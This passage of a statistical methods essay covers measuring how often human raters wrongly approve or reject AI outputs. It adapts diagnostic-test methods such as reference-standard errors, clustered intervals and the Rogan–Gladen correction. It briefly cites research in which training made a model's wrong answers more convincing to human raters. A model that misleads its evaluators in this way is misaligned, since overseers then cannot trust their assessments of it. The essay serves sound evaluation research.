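The last row should worry developers most, because convincing errors may fool both the raters and the experts who set the reference. The study then reports an FA of 11% when raters actually accept 20% of incorrect outputs. Experts who share the raters' training, sources or AI tools are more likely to make the same mistakes.

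*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that when fallible experts interpret both the test and the reference, uncorrected estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too low. The size of the error depends on how common the condition is and how well the experts agree. The paper recommends having several experts interpret the same data so that researchers can measure this agreement.

Small reference errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the same raters judge 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct, and the reference wrongly marks 2% of the correct outputs as incorrect. The reference then marks 69 outputs as incorrect, 19 of which are actually correct. The raters accept about 17 of those 19 and 10 of the 50 real errors, so FA appears to be 39% instead of 20%. The team could find most of these reference errors by re-checking the 69 outputs.

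### Which outputs get checked

The lenient rater's FA appeared to be 67% instead of 40% because experts had checked every approved output but only a third of the rejected ones. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. In medicine, the bias is usually in the opposite direction, because patients who test positive are more likely to receive the reference test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that sensitivity then looks too high and specificity too low. Similarly, checking mainly rejected outputs makes a rater's FA look too low and FR too high.

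Some studies of human judgment have made the mistake of verifying only positive judgments. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises two such studies, in which police officers assessed whether people had taken drugs. The researchers ran toxicology tests only on people the officers had judged impaired, so the tests could not reveal anyone the officers had wrongly cleared.

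Checking a random sample can solve most of the problem with modest effort. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive for rheumatic heart disease and a random sample of the other children received a full heart scan. The researchers then estimated the results for the unscanned children. For the lenient rater, simple scaling is enough. If the 10 rejected outputs that experts checked were a random sample of all 30, the 8 faulty ones represent 24 faulty outputs among the 30, which gives the true FA of 40%.

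Using different procedures to check different outputs can cause a similar bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an X-ray of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on later signs of a blood clot. A rater study would have the same weakness if experts ran the programs that raters approved but only skimmed the ones that raters rejected.

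### Re-checking only the disagreements

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that asking a third person who is right when a rater and the reference disagree is typically not recommended, because it gives biased estimates. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the method's problems.

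The bias arises because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so measured accuracy can rise but never fall. In the example of 200 outputs, suppose the reference was right every time and the raters made 30 mistakes. A third person reviews those 30 cases and wrongly sides with the raters in 6. Measured accuracy then rises from 85% to 88% only because of the third person's mistakes. If the raters and the reference have both accepted a faulty output, nobody reviews it again.

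Disagreements are still worth investigating. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports extra laboratory tests on cases where a new test for joint infections disagreed with the comparison method, but does not use them to recalculate the new test's accuracy. A rater study could do the same, and could also re-check a random sample of agreements. *From Small to Large* similarly checked its answer key by giving an auditor the doubtful questions shuffled with 60 randomly chosen questions that every model had answered correctly. The auditor did not know which were which.

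### Letting the rater's verdict into the reference

A test looks more accurate than it is if its own result helps decide what counts as correct, a problem called incorporation bias. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of a blood test for infections in newborns, found a version of this bias in 10 of 18 studies, where the older test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard.

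Suppose two experts disagree about 20 of 100 outputs, and the team lets the rater's verdict break the tie. The rater is automatically counted as right about all 20, so a rater who would have been right about half of them gains 10 percentage points of accuracy. The bias is harder to see if an AI model both advises the raters and helps set the reference answers, because raters who follow its bad advice will seem to be right.

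Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that researchers can avoid this bias by leaving out the test being evaluated when they combine several results into a reference. Raters' verdicts should therefore not count toward the reference they are judged against. People who set the reference should also reach their own conclusions before they see anyone else's. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers judged each task independently before they could consult the automated analysis.

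### What to report about the reference standard

STARD 2015, the list by Bossuyt and colleagues, already covers the choice of reference standard, blinding and missing results. It has no item for how often the reference standard is wrong, and a list for rater studies should add one. Authors would state:

- **Procedure:** what "correct" means, how the team established it, and the version of any tests, answer key or formal statement.
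- **Verifiers:** which people or models decided, their qualifications, and whether they shared training, sources or AI tools with the raters.
- **Blinding:** whether the verifiers knew the raters' verdicts or which model wrote the output.
- **Time:** the typical time they spent on each output, and any limit.
- **Agreement:** how often the verifiers agreed before any discussion, with their separate verdicts in the released data.
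- **Share verified:** how many approved and how many rejected outputs they checked, and how the team chose them.
- **Error rate:** an estimate of how often the reference wrongly passes and wrongly fails outputs, and how the team obtained it.
- **Changes:** any labels that the team corrected after seeing the raters' verdicts, with results before and after.

To estimate the reference's error rate, a second group of experts could re-check every output the reference marked incorrect and a random sample of those it marked correct, regardless of the raters' judgments. If that is too expensive, the team can show how its results would change under several plausible error rates. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans, recalculates sensitivity and specificity for nine combinations of assumed reference errors. The study could not measure agreement between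 its two radiologists because the dataset contained only their consensus verdicts.

### When there is no reference standard

If nobody can say which outputs are correct, a study should not report FA, FR or accuracy. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity in such cases. For raters, positive agreement would be the share of outputs approved by a comparison panel that the raters also approved, and negative agreement would be the share of outputs rejected by the panel that the raters also rejected. The arithmetic is the same as for accuracy, but the names don't imply that the panel is right. The study should also describe the panel in as much detail as it describes the raters.

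Statisticians can try to estimate accuracy without a reference by using latent class analysis, which treats the correct answer as unknown and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts from several raters or tests. The result depends on what researchers assume about mistakes the raters or tests share. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Researchers should therefore also report results under at least one other plausible assumption.

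Often only some outputs cannot be settled. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 unresolved questions separate and recorded why each one was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it. A rater study could do the same and report the range of possible results. If raters are right about 150 of 180 settled outputs and another 20 remain unsettled, their accuracy is 83% on the settled outputs and between 75% and 85% on all 200.

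## Uncertainty intervals and corrections for rater error

Even with a perfect reference standard, a published FA depends on which people judged which outputs, so a repeat of the study would give a somewhat different number. An interval shows how different it could be. Two teams' intervals are comparable only if both account for the same sources of chance variation, and many intervals leave out the differences between raters. Using the error rates from one study to correct the approval rate in another is also riskier than it looks.

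### One hundred verdicts

Suppose raters accept 48 of 100 incorrect outputs. The Wilson interval, a good default for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of verdicts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 38% to 58%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), does badly near 0% and 100%. If raters accept none of 20 incorrect outputs, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if there were no doubt at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

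Both formulas treat the verdicts as independent. *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique*, which analyzes survey data from clusters of households, states that neither interval is designed for clustering or unequal weights. Rater studies can easily have both. Verdicts are usually clustered because one person gives many of them, and Wen and colleagues also weighted their verdicts.

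Now suppose that 10 raters gave the 100 verdicts, each judging 10 different outputs, and that two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. Even this low a correlation means that the raters' individual FAs typically differ from the average by about 16 points. Survey researchers measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance under the actual design divided by the variance with independent observations. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where ρ is the correlation and m is the number of observations per cluster.

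Here the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the 100 verdicts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Using 53 as the sample size widens the Wilson interval to about 35% to 61%. This interval is probably still a little too narrow, because 10 people are too few to reliably estimate how much raters differ.

The wider interval can change the conclusion when two studies disagree. Suppose a second team uses the same design, but its raters accept only 30 of 100 incorrect outputs. The last row combines the two intervals by Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions.

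| | Ignoring clustering | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| First team, FA 48% | 38% to 58% | 35% to 61% |
| Second team, FA 30% | 22% to 40% | 19% to 43% |
| Difference, 18 points | 4 to 31 points | −1 to 35 points |

If both teams ignore clustering, their results seem to conflict. Once they allow for it, chance could explain the difference.

Collecting more verdicts from the same raters adds little precision. If the 10 raters judge 100 outputs each, the design effect rises to 10.9, and the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. The same number of verdicts from 100 raters judging 10 outputs each would be equivalent to 526. With a correlation of 0.1, verdicts from 10 raters can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent ones, however many outputs each rater judges.

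The explanatory paper for the *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* guideline already says that authors should use the design effect to correct their intervals. A checklist for rater studies could adopt this recommendation.

### Variation from raters, outputs and the reference standard

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling errors into parts that come from the difficulty of the item, from an annotator's stable tendencies, and from passing circumstances such as tiredness. A study needs several raters to estimate the part due to stable tendencies, and it needs repeat verdicts to isolate the part due to passing circumstances.

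Verdicts can cluster by output as well as by rater. If all 10 raters had judged the same 10 incorrect outputs, there would still be 100 verdicts but a very small sample of errors. Suppose two verdicts on the same output have a correlation of 0.3, because some errors are missed by nearly everyone. The design effect is then 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.6, and the interval runs from about 29% to 68%.

Teams that plan a study without tracking who gave which rating may recruit too few raters. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounting for raters' behaviour across items generally raised p-values. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxic language dataset.

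A larger sample does not average out errors in the reference standard. In an earlier example, a reference that marked 2% of correct outputs as incorrect made FA look like 39% instead of 20%. The Wilson interval around that 39% would run from about 28% to 51%, which excludes the true 20%. A team that has estimated the reference's error rates can account for them in the interval by repeatedly changing some of the labels at random, at those rates, and recalculating FA each time. If it has no such estimate, it should say that the interval assumes a perfect reference.

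### Who the results are meant to apply to

Radiologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because their studies also have several people judging many cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much the number of patients a study needs depends on what the team wants to generalise to. They took data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of scan. From these data, they calculated how many patients a new study with five radiologists would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in accuracy between the scans.

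| The result should apply to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Other radiologists and other patients | 213 |
| Other patients, but only these five radiologists | 126 |
| Other radiologists, but only these patients | 166 |

Most studies of AI outputs need the first kind of interval, which allows for variation in both raters and outputs. Without it, readers can't tell whether two teams' results really differ when the teams used different raters and outputs. The second kind is enough for a company that uses only its own reviewers, and the third suits the shared sets of outputs proposed earlier.

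Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for studies that aim to generalise to other readers. In their example, even 2,000 patients would not have been enough with three readers. They also complain that authors too often fail to say which population their conclusions apply to.

### Choosing a method

A clustered bootstrap is the simplest method when there are plenty of raters. It draws raters at random with replacement, keeps each rater's verdicts together, and recalculates FA. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* resampled radiologists this way to test whether they recognise X-rays they have seen before. With only about ten raters, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

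An interval computed by resampling accounts only for variation in whatever was resampled. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* resampled patients, not readers. Its first expert detected 91.6% of 438 findings on dental X-rays, with an interval from 88.8% to 94.1%. This interval accounts for variation among patients but not among experts. It is hardly wider than an ordinary Wilson interval, so clustering by patient made little difference there. A study that samples both raters and outputs should resample both.

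A mixed model is a regression with separate random terms for raters and outputs. It is more useful when people judged different numbers of outputs, or when the team wants to adjust for something like the time limit. It also estimates how much raters and outputs vary, which helps other teams plan their studies. But it requires more assumptions, and its results are in log odds, which the team has to convert back into percentages.

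Radiology's multi-reader methods work best for comparing two conditions, such as two models or work with and without AI help, when a fairly small group of raters judges the same outputs. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used a multi-reader analysis to assess how well readers' scores separated cancers from benign lumps, and mixed models to analyze sensitivity and specificity.

These methods also help researchers plan a study. In Hillis and Schartz's example, eight radiologists who each read both kinds of scan for 134 patients would make 2,144 readings. If a separate group of radiologists read each kind of scan, the study would need 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings for a similar chance of detecting the difference. A team that compares two models should therefore have the same people judge both if it can. If that is too much work for each person, the team can divide raters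 and outputs into groups, but it will then need reference labels for more outputs.

None of this is possible if the study didn't record who gave each verdict. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* had a similar problem because it had no record of which patient each image came from. It reported Wilson intervals and stated that they were not adjusted for clustering, which is much better than giving an interval without explanation.

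### What an interval would add to Wen and colleagues' tests

Wen and colleagues' study of misled raters accounted for differences between people by comparing each rater's error rate on the starting model's outputs with their error rate on the trained model's. A paired t-test gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 for the three setups. These show that the rises in error rate are unlikely to be due to which raters happened to be selected, but not how large the rises might be.

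Readers can approximate the intervals from the p-values if they assume that the tests were two-sided and that the average rater's error rate rose by as much as the published, weighted rate.

| Setup | Raters | Rise in overall error rate | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 35 | 15.6 points | 0.003 | 6 to 26 points |
| QuALITY, general reward | 35 | 7.4 points | 0.003 | 3 to 12 points |
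| APPS | 10 | 14.4 points | 0.049 | 0 to 29 points |

The first two setups have the same p-value, but their likely effects differ considerably in size. For programming, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to twice the published figure. This uncertainty matters because the programming result is the one that still looks fairly solid after the re-analysis by Chandna and colleagues.

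The tests also cover only the overall error rate, so the headline figures for FA have neither a test nor an interval. The programming figures, 29.6% and 47.9%, are close to those of the two invented teams above, but the two intervals in that table would be the wrong way to compare them, because the same people judged both models and someone lenient with one is likely to be lenient with the other. Wen and colleagues could have calculated an interval for the difference between the two figures, which might well be narrower.

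### Correcting the approval rate

A developer often has many verdicts from raters and few trusted labels. If FA and FR are known, the earlier formula for the approval rate can be solved for the share of correct outputs:

c = (approval − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the lenient rater in the first example, who approved 70% of outputs with an FA of 40% and an FR of 10%, it gives (0.70 − 0.40)/0.50 = 60%, the true base rate.

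In practice, FA and FR are themselves estimates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both a rater's verdict and a trusted label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an interval that allows for this. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, it is c ± 1.96 times the square root of

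[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − c)² FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + c² FR(1 − FR)/m₁] / (1 − FR − FA)²

where a is the approval rate among n new outputs, and the calibration set contains m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct outputs. The first term reflects the limited number of new verdicts, and the other two reflect the limited calibration set.

Suppose the lenient rater approves 700 of 1,000 new outputs, and the error rates come from a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. A Wilson interval for the approval rate runs from 67% to 73%, which excludes the true share of correct outputs, 60%. The corrected interval runs from about 48% to 73%. Even an unlimited number of new verdicts would narrow it only to about 50% to 71%, because the calibration set stays the same.

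Lee and colleagues studied automated judges. In their simulations, corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did except at a few values of c. The formula treats verdicts as independent, so a team that applied it to a group of people would also have to account for clustering, for example by resampling raters in both datasets.

The correction may also not be the best use of trusted labels. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen new outputs directly, they would estimate the 60% to within about 7 points, a narrower interval than the corrected one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared these two strategies with language models as judges. The correction needed fewer trusted labels than direct checking for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on a text benchmark, and for none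 on a benchmark with images.

The correction is therefore most attractive when an earlier study has already estimated the error rates, but that is also when it is riskiest.

### Youden's J

The denominator of the correction, J = 1 − FR − FA, is called Youden's J. It is the rate at which raters approve correct outputs minus the rate at which they approve incorrect ones. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a rater who approves outputs without reading them, whatever share they approve.

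The approval rate equals FA + cJ, so estimating c from it means subtracting FA and dividing by J. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of ten points in c. The table shows how the interval widens as J falls, with half the outputs correct, FA equal to FR, and the same sample sizes as before.

| J | FA and FR | Corrected estimate of a true 50% |
|---|---|---|
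| 0.8 | 10% | ± 6 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | ± 14 points |
| 0.2 | 40% | ± 37 points |
| 0.1 | 45% | ± 76 points, so no information |

Human raters can have a very low J. In EduPanel, Dong and colleagues' study of planted errors, the experts' FA of 56% and FR of 10% give a J of 0.34. For the starting model in Wen and colleagues' general-reward setup, J was about 0.18 if half the answers were correct. On the same assumption, the raters' error rate of 58.5% after training with the task-specific reward would make J negative. Raters would then have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, and no correction could make their verdicts a sensible measure of progress.

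### Error rates borrowed from another model

Suppose a team measures FA and FR on one model's outputs and uses them to correct the approval rate of another model. The estimate of c for the second model is then off by

[(1 − c)(difference in FA) − c(difference in FR)] / J

where each difference is the second model's true rate minus the borrowed one, c is the second model's true share of correct outputs, and J comes from the borrowed rates. A mismatch between the models is thus magnified in the same way as sampling error, but a larger sample does not reduce it.

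Fiedler derives this bias in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and shows how severe it can be on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two automated judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, without seeing their final answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives the estimated difference, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

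| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, biology | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected approval rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The uncorrected comparison already ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order, and applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma made the error much larger. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. It approved 69.9% of Gemma's answers. With Qwen's FA of 60.5% and J of 0.38, the formula gave Gemma an accuracy of about 24%, compared with its true accuracy of 76.6%.

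Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but J for Gemma was so low (0.09 and 0.18) that the intervals became useless. Another method, PPI++, starts from trusted labels on each model's own outputs and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, but a small difference does not make it safe to use a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

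The correction can fail even when J stays the same. If raters become more lenient, so that FA rises by 10 points and FR falls by 10 points, J does not change. With a J of 0.5, however, the corrected estimate is 20 points too high. The search experiments suggested that people may be especially prone to such shifts when faults become rare. Reports should therefore give FA and FR separately, not only J.

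### The same danger with people

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler both studied automated judges, so applying their results to human raters is an inference. The algebra is the same for any judge, and Choi and colleagues also derived the correction for human labels but did not test it on people. People's error rates probably vary from one model to the next at least as much as an automated judge's.

Wen and colleagues' programming results show how the correction could go wrong if it uses an FA measured before the model was trained. Suppose raters approve 60% of a trained model's programs, and assume FR is 20%. With the FA measured before training, 29.6%, the estimated share of correct programs is (0.60 − 0.296)/0.504, or about 60%. With the FA measured after training, 47.9%, the estimate is 0.121/0.321, or 38%.

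Now suppose that 40% of the programs were correct before training. With the old error rates, raters would have approved about 50% of them. If approval then rose to 60%, a developer still using the old FA would conclude that the share of correct programs had risen from 40% to 60%. Using the new FA for the programs written after training would show that the share had fallen from 40% to 38%.

The exact figures in this example mean little, because it assumes that FR is constant and uses an FA that covers only questions both models got wrong. The new FA is also uncertain, and if the interval from 35% to 61% applies to it, the corrected share of correct programs could be from 0% to about 55%. By measuring FA again with 10 raters, the developer would learn not to trust the apparent improvement, but not how good the model is.

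A team should not use another study's error rates to correct its own approval rates unless it has checked those error rates on a sample of the new model's outputs, with its own raters and conditions. That sample may be enough to estimate correctness directly, which would make the correction unnecessary.

### What the item should ask for

A checklist item on statistics could ask authors to state:

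- **Unit of analysis:** whether they analysed verdicts, outputs or raters, with the number of each and the number of verdicts per rater and per output.
- **Sources of variance:** whether the interval allows for different raters, different outputs and errors in the reference standard, which method they used, and to which raters and outputs the result applies.
- **Planned sample size:** the intended numbers of raters, correct outputs and incorrect outputs, the smallest difference the study was meant to detect, and the correlation they assumed within raters.
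- **Comparisons:** an interval for the difference itself, and whether the same raters judged both sets of outputs.
- **Error rates per model version:** FA and FR for each version, with counts and intervals, and never one pooled pair for several models.
- **Corrections:** the uncorrected approval rate beside the corrected one, J, and which model, raters and calibration set the error rates came from.

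A team that has rater error rates only for an older version of the model should report the uncorrected approval rate as its main result. It can also report corrected rates for several plausible values of FA and FR, if it states that none of those values was measured on the new model.
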